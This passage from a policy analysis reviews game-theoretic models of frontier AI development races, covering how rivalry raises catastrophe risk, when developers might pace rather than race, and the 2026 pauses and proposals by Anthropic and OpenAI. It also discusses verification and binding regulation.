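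More generally, safe development is better for the developers as a group if *p* is above 1 − 1/*v*, which is 33 per cent when *v* is 1.5. But for two developers, imitation favours safety only if *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*v*), or 78 per cent. In between, they end up with a result that is worse for both. For *N* developers, the higher threshold is

*p* > 1 − 1/(*N* × *H* × *v*)

where *H* is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/*N*. With five developers it is 94 per cent. The lower threshold stays at 33 per cent whatever the number of developers, so the range of risks at which rivalry does damage grows as more developers join.

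Han and colleagues explain that a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe developer, who then wins. A safe developer gets a share of the prize only if every rival is safe too, so its caution is less likely to be rewarded when it has more rivals. If each rival has a 10 per cent chance of being unsafe, the chance of facing at least one unsafe rival is 10 per cent with one rival and 34 per cent with four.

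Han and colleagues find that when *p* is below 33 per cent, unsafe development is better for everyone and should not be restrained. "Everyone" here means the developers, because the model counts only their winnings, and in its main version a setback harms only the developer that caused it. That conclusion therefore cannot carry over to an existential catastrophe, although the two thresholds can, at least in part. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which safe rivals lose their payoffs after a setback too. When the prize was close, this made almost no difference, because a safe developer beaten by an unsafe one had already lost the prize.

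Unsafe behaviour also depends on which developers compete with each other. In the basic model, any developer may compete with any other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, ran the same game on networks where a few developers have many connections and most have few, and found much less unsafe behaviour. On regular grids, where all developers have about the same number of neighbours, the results were almost the same as in the basic model. I think the leading AI companies are closer to the basic model, since there are fewer than ten and each competes with all the others.

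### How fast rivals go

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a takeoff that begins when AI can do the engineering work of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each choose what share of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. Safety research always gets 5 per cent, and customers get the rest. The model therefore tests whether rivals go too fast, not how much they choose to devote to safety. But going too fast leaves them less safe, because a slower developer has learned more about safety by the time it reaches each level of capability.

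Gan measures danger as a hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs, given that none has occurred yet. The cumulative hazard is the sum of this hazard over the whole takeoff. A cumulative hazard of 0.12 means about an 11 per cent chance of catastrophe, and one of 1.39 means a 75 per cent chance.

A developer accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard by enough to make up for what the developer loses by waiting. With three developers, that reduction has to be 8.3 hundredths, which Gan divides into three parts:

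- **Discounting** accounts for 0.25. Profits are worth less the later they come, and Gan assumes that they lose 0.25 per cent of their value each month.
- **The unpriced share of the common hazard** accounts for 0.5. A catastrophe at any developer would destroy the stakes of all three, but each developer counts only its own loss. It therefore demands three times as large a reduction to make up for the same discounting.
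- **The contest for the prize** accounts for 7.5. A developer that arrives earlier improves its chance of becoming the market leader, at its rivals' expense.

The reduction required for a racing developer to wait a month is *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π, where *N* is the number of developers, *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly a head start affects the odds of winning, and π is the prize as a share of everything the developers stand to gain. If all three developers acted as one, the required reduction would be only *r*, because one of them wins the prize however fast they all go. A racing developer therefore needs a reduction 33 times as large.

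The contest has this effect even though a head start is far from decisive in the model. A year's lead multiplies a developer's odds of beating a rival by 2.5. By the same formula, a seven-week lead, the recent median, multiplies them by only about 1.13.

| Situation | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing developers | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
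| Three racing developers | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing developers | 95% (the maximum) | 15 months | 81% |
| Three developers, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Under the common rule, all developers spend the same share on capability, set at the level that is best for them as a group. The takeoff then lasts 69 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 6 per cent.

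The 75 per cent is an assumption. Gan took it and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then set the strength of the contest so that three racing developers would spend 50 per cent of their computing power on capability. The row for three racing developers therefore restates Gan's assumptions, while the other rows show what happens in the model when the number of developers or the rules change.

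The benefit of waiting is also largely an assumption. In the model, a year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the hazard at every later stage by 64 per cent. If safety research achieved nothing, waiting would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule would not slow anyone down. The common rule would also almost stop capability research for years while computing power doubles every six months. A rule that allowed a delay of at most one year would still leave a 47 per cent chance of catastrophe.

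### If the danger is smaller

Gan repeats the calculation with a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the figure that the forecasting group Samotsvety gave in 2022 for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. The risk is then 25 per cent if developers race and 3.8 per cent if they follow the common rule. Rivalry still accounts for most of the risk, but the gap between the two cases shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. A racing developer is about seven times as hard to persuade to wait as the developers would be as a group, down from 33 times.

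The cause of the racing also becomes less clear. In the 75 per cent case, removing the contest first closes 91 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each developer already counts all the hazard that its own research adds, removing the contest closes only the last 39 per cent. The order matters because the contest and the uncounted hazard multiply each other's effects. A developer that counts only a third of the harm it does responds three times as strongly to any private gain from speed, including a better chance at the prize. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65 per cent of the gap in the 75 per cent case and 44 per cent in the 25 per cent case.

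Surveys of AI researchers have found median estimates of the chance of catastrophe of 5 to 10 per cent, which is below the range in which the model works as intended. If the chance at full speed is less than about 12 per cent, impatience and the hazard developers don't take into account are enough to make them put more than half of their spending into capability, even with no prize for speed. Gan argues that the chance during a full-speed takeoff should be higher than the survey estimates, which also cover futures without one. Impatience may also increase with the danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* cites work by Growiec and Prettner in which people grow more impatient as existential risk rises and so invest less in reducing it.

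The length of the takeoff also affects how hard developers race. Gan varied it from nine to 36 months, keeping the strength of the contest and the 75 per cent risk at full speed unchanged. Developers raced at the maximum in a nine-month takeoff but spent only 33 per cent on capability in a 36-month one. Each month of a short takeoff is more dangerous, so developers avoid more risk by hurrying through it.

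### What another rival adds

In the table, going from two developers to three raises the chance of catastrophe by 22 percentage points, and going from three to four raises it by another 6. The whole increase comes from developers hurrying more, because Gan assumes that the number of developers wouldn't change the total hazard if they all kept to the same speed. At the same speed, each of four developers would therefore be less dangerous than each of three.

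It may be more natural to assume that a fourth developer adds a hazard of its own, so Gan also considers a variant of the model in which each developer's hazard at a given speed is the same however many developers there are. The hazard reduction that each developer demands in return for a month's delay is then highest with three developers, at 8.3 hundredths, and falls to about 8.0 with four and 7.5 with five. Past three, a head start adds less to a developer's chance of winning, so each one may slow down a little when a rival joins. The total risk still rises with each added developer in every case that Gan calculated, from one to five, because more developers could cause a catastrophe. Gan notes that this is a numerical result and need not hold in general.

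A new rival may also take money and chips from the others instead of bringing its own. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety. Splitting the pool among more firms shifts it towards speed and raises the risk of doom. This is the most direct support for premise 2, because firms in this model choose how much to spend on safety, while Gan holds safety spending fixed.

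Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. With fewer firms, each expects to gain from reaching AGI. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work, Dziuda explains that a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it joins the race, so it may as well join and hope to win. On this account, an executive can sincerely warn that AGI may be disastrous and still spend billions on building it.

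Extra resources always bring AGI sooner. When the number of firms is below the same critical number, they can also make AGI safer, because a firm with more to spend can put more into both speed and safety. In this model, limits on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe when there are only a few developers.

### What one developer's restraint achieves

In Gan's model, one developer that slows down alone reduces the chance of catastrophe by about a quarter as much as a common rule for all three would. If it cuts its spending on capability from 50 per cent to 0.06 per cent, its two rivals cut theirs only to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. The same limit on all three would bring it down to 6 per cent. With a milder limit of 10 per cent, acting alone achieves only a slightly larger share of the joint reduction. The risk falls to 68 per cent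 if one developer adopts the limit and to 52 per cent if all three do.

Most of that benefit comes from the developer that slows down. I calculate from the model's figures that the risk would fall to about 61 per cent even if the rivals did not react, so their response accounts for only about four of the 18 percentage points.

Rivals might even speed up when one developer slows down. Gan shows that they follow a slight slowdown only if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each developer keeps whether or not it wins, where *N* is the number of developers. That is three times with three developers and eight times with four, so one developer's example is less likely to spread in a larger field. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful. In their model, rivals should respond to a credible promise of caution by slowing down too, which can leave every firm better off.

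The developers in Gan's model also choose one level of spending and stick to it, so they cannot reward a rival for slowing down or respond when it speeds up. Developers that can adjust as they go may do better. For example, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by Fudenberg and Koh, two evenly matched firms sometimes both pause.

Requiring all developers to spend more on safety helps, but they undo some of the benefit by going faster. When Gan raises the safety share from 5 to 25 per cent for all three developers, they put all their remaining computing power into capability. The risk falls to 54 per cent, but it would fall to 4 per cent if a common rule also limited their speed. Gan draws the same conclusion about the White House accord of September 2026, in which companies agreed to safety audits but not to any limit on speed.

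Publishing every discovery immediately would work better in the model, since nobody could get ahead and each developer's research would advance all of them. They would then slow to the pace the common rule would set, even without the rule. This does not contradict what Armstrong and colleagues found about public information, because the teams in their model learn how capable their rivals are but do not gain the rivals' capabilities. Gan accepts that real publication falls well short of the ideal, because companies publish late and keep some research secret, and foreign rivals read what they publish.

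### Sales, reputation and liability

Some safety work helps a developer sell its products, although Armstrong et al. and Han et al. treat safety purely as a burden. For example, a company will not buy an AI agent that deletes its files. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that spending on safety is hard to separate from spending on quality, and that for many kinds of accident, fierce competition should produce a good deal of both.

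The same paper argues that companies neglect catastrophic risks, citing a growing number of reports that leading companies have rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. These reports do not show how much companies spend on safety, or how much more they would spend without rivals. But competition probably gives companies more reason to prevent ordinary accidents than catastrophes. Customers notice deleted files and can switch to another product. They cannot easily see a flaw that will only matter in a much more powerful system, and after an existential catastrophe nobody can switch. Premise 2 is therefore most convincing for precautions that customers cannot judge.

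Fear for its reputation could also keep a developer careful, but perhaps not when it matters most. In the model of Han and colleagues, an unsafe developer that gets caught loses its income for that stage of the race. This is a strong deterrent when the final prize is far away. If unsafe developers are never caught, constant safety beats unsafe development only when the risk of a setback is above 64 per cent, given the costs the model uses as an example. If they have a 50 per cent chance of being caught at each stage, constant safety does better whatever the risk. But when the prize is close, the chance of being caught makes almost no difference, even if the penalty lasts for several stages, because the lost income is tiny compared with the prize. If that is right, reputation will restrain developers less and less as they approach AGI, unless being caught can also lose them the prize.

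Liability would address the problem more directly, by making each developer bear more of the cost of any catastrophe it causes. Gan's figures give some idea of the possible effect. If each developer had to count in full the losses its research might impose on the other two, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 33 per cent, or from 25 to about 8 per cent in the less dangerous case, even with the contest for the prize unchanged. A charge that also covered losses to the public should reduce the risk further. Developers would have to pay it in advance, for instance through compulsory insurance, since nobody could collect damages after an existential catastrophe.

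## When rival developers hold back

Premise 3 is that developers and their governments cannot restrain one another in time. In most of the models in the previous section, each developer makes one choice and keeps to it. Real developers can watch their rivals and change course, and in 2026 some slowed parts of their work. Whether such restraint can last depends on how much danger they see, how much they can observe each other, and how much the winner stands to gain.

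### When pacing beats racing

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can change speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the capability that safety research and institutions can currently handle, rises at a fixed rate *g* between 0 and 1. There is a risk of disaster only while at least one firm is above the threshold, and a disaster would permanently end both firms' profits.

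Each firm's profit grows with its own capability, at a rate α, and shrinks with its rival's, at a smaller rate β. Suppose α is 0.6 and β is 0.4, with time in years. A year of research at full speed then raises a firm's own profit by 82 per cent and cuts its rival's by 33 per cent. Suppose also that the threshold rises at half of full speed (*g* = 0.5), and that the hazard is the same, λ, at any distance above it.

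If both firms race, their profits grow at α − β, or 0.2 a year. If both pace, meaning they advance together exactly at the threshold, their profits grow at 0.1 a year but there is no risk of disaster. Racing therefore adds 0.1 a year to growth but carries a disaster risk of λ a year, so both firms are better off pacing if λ is above 0.1.

That does not make a firm slow down when its rival refuses to. A leader that slows to the threshold's pace loses (1 − *g*)α, or 0.3 a year, of its own growth, so against a rival that always races, it gains by slowing only if λ is above 0.3. The two cutoffs, (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, divide the values of λ into three regions.

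| Hazard above the threshold | Chance of disaster in a year | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Below 9.5% | Racing only |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 9.5% to 26% | Racing or pacing |
| Above 0.3 | Above 26% | Pacing, but not racing |

Below the lower cutoff, both firms race because they prefer to, so more trust between them would change nothing. Everyone else may still lose badly, since the firms in the model count only their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also cared about the harm to society would race in fewer cases.

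The middle region resembles the assurance game, and both firms prefer the outcome in which they pace. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader slows to the threshold's pace and its rival keeps racing after drawing level. The leader ends up with about 1.5 per cent less than if it had raced from the start. If the rival had stopped racing when it drew level, the same slowdown would have led to permanent safety.

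Under pacing, the firm that is behind races until it catches up, while the leader waits, either immediately or after a short further sprint. A leader that holds back in this way must expect to lose its lead.

Restraint also has to begin early enough. A pause stops progress but leaves existing models in use, and they stay dangerous until safety research catches up with them. In the example above, if the hazard is 0.2 and the firms discount future profits at 0.3 a year, two evenly matched firms will pause if safety research can catch up in less than about 19 months and keep racing otherwise.

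### What makes pacing easier

Greater danger favours pacing, provided the firms know about it. Faster safety research does too, because firms that keep to the threshold then give up less growth. If the threshold rises at 0.8 of full speed instead of 0.5, the cutoffs fall from 0.1 and 0.3 to 0.04 and 0.12. Patience makes no difference when the hazard is constant, but if the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, patient firms give more weight to the larger dangers late in a race.

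Firms also find pacing easier when they can see each other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh consider a version in which each firm's new capabilities stay hidden for a fixed lag before it deploys them. A firm that secretly races during the lag builds a lead that its rival cannot undo by racing afterwards. With the numbers used above and a hazard of 0.2, firms can sustain pacing with a lag of up to about 2.9 years. With a hazard of 0.12, only slightly above the lower cutoff, the limit is about six months. Above the upper cutoff, they can sustain pacing with a lag of any length.

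This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information about capabilities can make a race more dangerous. In their model, each team chooses a safety level only once, so it can use the information only to judge when a gamble is worthwhile. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to what they see, and a firm that expects its rival to respond has less reason to race ahead.

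Cooperation between the firms can be unsafe for everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh find that, for some parameter values, both firms earn more by taking turns at risky development than by staying at the threshold forever.

### The suicide region

David Tan reaches a much bleaker conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. He models two players who each decide when to deploy an AGI. The winner takes almost everything, and a catastrophe harms both players equally, whoever causes it.

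A simplified version shows why the size of the catastrophe does not deter them. Suppose the winner's prize is worth 10 and the loser gets nothing. Whoever deploys first has a 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in which each player loses 100. Deploying first is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45, and letting the rival deploy first is worth −50, so going first is better by 5. If each player would lose 1,000 instead, the values would be −495 and −500, and the difference would still be 5.

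Tan calls this the cancellation effect, because the loss from a catastrophe appears on both sides of the comparison and drops out. His "suicide region" is the set of conditions in which players deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. A worse catastrophe enlarges the region, because players then expect a loss under more conditions but still don't wait. Tan also predicts that smaller disasters, or "warning shots", will not stop the race, because the winner will still take everything.

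Tan's comparison omits the case in which nobody deploys because he assumes the race is already under way and the rival will go ahead. That case would be worth 0 to both players. He contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players decide before the race begins. In that model, cooperation can be stable if the loss from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first.

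Three assumptions separate Tan's result from Fudenberg and Koh's:

- **What waiting achieves.** Fudenberg and Koh's leader makes everyone safer by stopping at the threshold, because the danger depends on the most capable system. In Tan's model the rival deploys anyway, so waiting prevents nothing.
- **What second place is worth.** Fudenberg and Koh's follower keeps earning and can catch up, while Tan's gets almost nothing.
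- **Whether choices are final.** Firms that choose a speed can pause, watch and resume. A single deployment that settles the race leaves no later round in which to punish a rival for going first.

Fudenberg and Koh's model better fits a long period of commercial competition, while Tan's better fits the last weeks before one developer gains a decisive strategic advantage. Restraint may therefore become harder to sustain as developers get closer to such an advantage.

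Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that even such high stakes do not make racing rational for states. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a state that is losing the race has a reason to attack before its rival finishes. The state that wins may lose control of what it has built. Both states would then prefer mutual restraint to a race, so they face a trust dilemma, also called an assurance game. This conclusion holds only if states think these dangers outweigh the prize. A government that expected to win safely, without being attacked, would race even if it trusted its rival.

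### What developers did in 2026

Some developers' safety policies already made restraint depend on rivals. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models, included a pledge to stop development if safeguards were inadequate, until a new version dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change did not bind other developers, and it spared Anthropic a disadvantage. It also removed the guarantee of a pause when developers are level, which is when one firm's restraint is least useful unless the other also holds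 back.

In July, 1,386 employees of the companies with the most advanced AI models signed an open letter. According to Fudenberg and Koh, it urged the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to pace AI development. The letter did not commit the companies to anything or require them to give anything up, but it showed that many of the people doing the work wanted a way to slow down.

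OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their work after incidents involving their own AI agents, but none of these pauses required a rival to stop. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week halt to some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, as Axios (2026) reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Anthropic (2026), in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, described halting outside cybersecurity tests and pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. It said this had a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

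These cases count against at least the strongest form of Tan's prediction about warning shots. Both companies slowed down after disasters far short of a catastrophe. But the pauses were short or partial, and neither company was about to win everything by continuing.

#### The September essay and what followed

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He proposed three steps, according to *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026). First, AI companies would bring in outside evaluators. Second, companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would work with authoritarian ones as far as possible.

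Anthropic adopted the first step without waiting for other developers. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it a "great idea" and promised to follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). This is the clearest recorded case of one developer's action prompting another's, although it did not limit either company's speed.

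The promise has been hard to keep. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the access that evaluators have received but writes that it falls short of what an employee would get. He attributes the gap to the difficulty and expense of protecting intellectual property. An evaluator with full access might learn what competitors most want to know.

On 25 September, the US government announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China and a wider dialogue on superintelligence (Axios, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). These talks could lead to mutual limits, but they do not set any themselves.

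Four days later, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. It covered more leading American developers than any other step in 2026, but it was voluntary, had no legal force and included no Chinese company. The signatories took on the expense of audits but did not have to slow development.

#### The delay and proposals of November

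In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei announced a larger sacrifice. Anthropic had postponed pre-training its next model, the long first stage in which a model acquires most of its abilities, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that no incident had prompted the delay. The company wanted better alignment and better protection for the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy it.

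A six-week delay is nearly as long as the median model has recently led the field, which is seven weeks. If Anthropic is developing AI twice as fast as it was a year earlier, as METR estimated, it now makes as much progress in six weeks as it did in twelve weeks then. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

However, Anthropic gave up less than six weeks of progress, because smaller research projects continued and would make up for part of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Investors did not seem alarmed. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading less than two weeks before, rose by 15.9 per cent on the day of the essay. One day's price can have many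 causes, so the rise does not prove that the delay did Anthropic no harm.

Anthropic took other steps at the same time:

- It moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, with more than 100 others to follow.
- It barred each new model that advances the frontier from research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work.
- It put new general releases of frontier models on hold until it could detect misuse better.

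These steps applied only to Anthropic, and the company could reverse them. Amodei describes them as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own statement the same day. They proposed limits on how much more intelligent than people an AI may become, which developers could relax as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would also have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each level of capability. They proposed these limits because even a perfectly aligned system might slip out of human control if nobody could understand it.

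OpenAI suggested using perplexity, alongside other tests, to mark the levels. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, and a lower score means better predictions. OpenAI also decided to publish its own perplexity scores over time, even though they are commercially sensitive, NDTV Profit reported. Rivals don't have to do the same, but the scores let them see progress at OpenAI that they otherwise couldn't. The proposed limits would not restrict OpenAI until there was an agreement on them.

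### Objections to holding back

#### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of spreading fear to pursue regulatory capture, in which established companies use rules to protect themselves from competition. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, made a similar complaint about Amodei's November proposals. He argued that rules only companies with many lawyers can afford would let incumbents keep new competitors out, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He also called the regulator the plan's single point of failure, saying that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but didn't address how to align the officials with power over it.

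Amodei's proposed law would cover only frontier developers, exempting smaller companies. This addresses the complaint about small firms' costs, but not the concern that newcomers reaching the frontier would face rules that incumbents helped write. The limits would also apply to Anthropic, and might constrain it more than most developers because AI already leads so much of its research. But a shared slowdown would also make the current leaders harder to overtake.

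One defence against capture is to have someone else choose the evaluators. The Decoder describes an earlier Anthropic proposal under which developers would hire independent evaluators with no financial ties to them. A rating and assignment system would stop developers from picking the most lenient evaluators. Developers would also publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents to a government agency within 15 days.

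Others think the November plan is too weak. Congressman Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence permanently, responded that the country must ban AI too powerful for humans to control (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). thezvi doubts that a law could specify a risk report that would be hard for an unwilling company to game. These opposing criticisms both depend on who sets the limits and whether a developer can evade them.

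#### Antitrust law

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output. A pact to delay new models could look like that kind of agreement, whatever its purpose. Altman said in September that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News. A company plainly needs no exemption to act alone, but it is less clear that rivals could jointly limit their speed without one.

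The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model hold back without signing an agreement, because each expects that if it races, the other will too. Economists use much the same reasoning to explain how companies keep prices high without an explicit deal, so a court might have trouble distinguishing this restraint from price collusion. A legal limit would avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making one between themselves.

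#### Rivals who do not join

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk also voiced support for slowing down after Amodei's September essay. Google still released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, Freedom Bunker reported. These releases were not a response to Anthropic's delay, which Anthropic had not yet revealed, and they don't necessarily mean Google was training new models faster.

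China is the usual reason for refusing to go further. Amodei called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, he argues, authoritarian states must not build AI first. He proposes slowing down by less than the American lead and protecting that lead with controls on chip exports and on China's remote use of data centres. He estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead, which leaves room for a six-week delay but not for a series of long ones. thezvi thinks there is room for more delay, especially because a rival that catches up may still struggle to advance the frontier.

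In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Ali Dasdan argues that AI is harder to restrain than nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. His reasons are that the same systems have civilian and military uses, newcomers can enter more easily, AI has no good substitute, and economic and military motives align. He also considers verification impossible. As an example of competition overwhelming good intentions, he cites the war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years.

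Elinor Ostrom's research on shared resources, which Dasdan reviews, offers a better comparison for AI developers than two countries at war, because the developers share customers, investors and staff. Ostrom found that communities could protect shared resources when the group was small, its boundaries were clear, its members could monitor one another, and penalties rose with repeated offences. There are few frontier developers and their identities are well known, but they did almost no monitoring of one another before 2026 and still have no agreed penalties.

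### Which conditions hold

The case for restraint depends on which estimate of the danger one accepts. The previous section used chances of catastrophe of 75 and 25 per cent over an 18-month takeoff. If the risk is spread evenly, these give hazards of about 0.92 and 0.19 a year. With the example cutoffs of 0.1 and 0.3, developers would have reason to pace at the higher hazard even against a rival that races, but at the lower one only if they expect restraint from each other. The survey medians of 5 to 10 per cent would give hazards of 0.03 to 0.07, below the 0.1 cutoff, so both firms would prefer a race.

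The cutoffs are illustrative, and a more profitable race would raise them. If racing doubled both firms' profits every year, the lower cutoff would be about 0.35, above all but the largest of these hazards. So developers who believe AGI is dangerous may still prefer to race if they also believe it will be extremely lucrative. The calculation also assumes that developers care only about profits. Anthropic's delay, which no rival or law required, suggests that at least one developer also cares about something else, or sees an advantage in appearing to care.

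The pace of safety research is harder to judge. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) calls the productivity of safety research the central unknown, since nobody has measured how much a month of it reduces the danger. If safety research is slow, developers give up more growth by waiting for it, and they are more likely to be so far ahead of it already that a pause doesn't look worthwhile.

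The evidence on developers' patience is mixed. OpenAI held off going public in 2026 while it worked on safety, but Anthropic's shareholders can now see its results every quarter.

Visibility improved during the year, though probably not enough. Evaluators gained some access to Anthropic and OpenAI, and METR published part of what it learned about Anthropic's pace. But OpenAI complained in November that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards. When developers cannot see one another's best models, pacing is most fragile in the middle region, where they must rely on expectations.

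The two-firm model also makes restraint look easier than it would be among the nine companies near the front. One rival's pause gives a developer little reassurance if seven others may be racing. The reward for leading could also change. As long as the lead keeps changing hands and second place remains profitable, conditions resemble those Fudenberg and Koh describe. If one developer comes close to a decisive strategic advantage, conditions will resemble those Tan describes, and the pauses of 2026 would then be a poor guide to what its rivals will do.

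Premise 3 is therefore too strong if it means that no developer can hold back, since two did so at some disadvantage to themselves. If it means that developers cannot yet make *others* hold back, it fits the record to December 2026 well, because pledges spread from one company to another but limits on speed did not.

### Verification

In the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model, verification can be enough to turn a race into mutual restraint. They suggest embedded evaluators, because an evaluator who reports on models still in development shortens how long a rival can race in secret. The evaluator would need to reveal a developer's progress without giving away its methods, or the inspections would help everyone catch up.

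An inspector has to see different things depending on the rule. Gan compares six rules, most of them based on proposals by the AI Futures Project.

| Rule | What it requires | What inspectors must see |
|---|---|---|
| Computing floors | Minimum shares of computing power for customers and for safety research | The use of each share, and published safety research |
| Full pause | All computing power goes to customers | No training or improvement of models |
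| Pause with safety research | Capability research stops and its share goes to safety | No capability research under the name of safety |
| Delay on research models | Capability research relies on models several months old | Which model does the research |
| Safety floor | More safety research, at customers' expense | The use of each share, and published safety research |
| Risk ceiling | The monthly hazard stays below a cap | The hazard itself |

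Inspectors can count chips and measure electricity far more easily than they can measure a hazard. Gan cites earlier findings that computing power is detectable and that its use for training can be separated from its use for serving customers. These findings weaken Dasdan's claim that verification is impossible, but only for rules about computing power. The risk ceiling limits the danger people care about, although it relies on experts to estimate that danger, which has never occurred.

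Anthropic's 14-day wait is a mild version of the delay on research models. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified government agency could extend. In the AI Futures Project's example, the delay is nine months. Inspectors would have to work out which model wrote a piece of research code, which is difficult when thousands of copies of several models work on the same project.

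Tan argues that good verification slows a race during development but leaves it unstable at the "breakout" stage, when one player could win before the others respond. Learning that a rival has broken the rules helps little if there is no time left to act. He suggests sharing the prize so that coming second is no longer a disaster.

### Binding common rules

A binding rule changes the payoffs as well as the information. It can therefore work in the low-hazard region, where developers want to race and would not choose restraint even if they trusted each other. Amodei proposed five elements for a federal law in November:

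- Developers would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, not only before releasing it.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models and could block training, internal use or release.
- Every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, on the model of bank supervision.
- New, much more capable models would face the 60 to 90-day wait before helping to build their successors.
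- Developers could not pass certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety.

The last element is the closest to Fudenberg and Koh's safety threshold, and to what Altman and Brockman proposed. Amodei gave no figures for the levels and would let a qualified agency set them. He prefers such levels to a cap on computing power. They would track the danger more closely, but a developer could dispute a test result more easily than a count of its chips.

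A regulator's promise to keep the danger low would also conflict with its promise that delay will not hand the lead to a rival. Gan examines whether it can keep both. In his scenario, the leading country can delay for about a year without losing its lead. Adding this to the 18 months of a full-speed takeoff gives the regulator 30 months. It wants to keep the hazard near 1 per cent a month, but without further safety research, the final model's hazard would be 57 times this limit.

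Cutting the hazard by that much means halving it almost six times. If developers put all their computing power into safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17.2 months, which fits within 30 months. If safety research were less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, the work would take more than 30 months, and the regulator would have to break one of its promises.

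Building the more capable models also takes time. Gan proposes that a developer begin with safety research alone and follow its original development path later. Because computing power quadruples each year in the scenario, a developer that starts a year late can keep to the original pace with one-eighth of its computing power instead of half, and continue using the rest for safety research.

This plan is sure to work if safety research is at least 21 per cent more productive than the minimum that any plan would need. At that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent instead of 75 per cent. Customers lose all of the value of AI services in the first two years, and 13 per cent of the value over five years. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, the cheapest version of the plan needs only 7.5 months of safety work at the start, and customers lose 4.1 per cent of the value over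 five years.

These figures are based on the AI Futures Project's judgements, not on measurements. The model also leaves out the rival's response and assumes there is time for a year's delay. If Chinese developers were only six months behind and needed no longer than that to catch up, the deadline would be much tighter.

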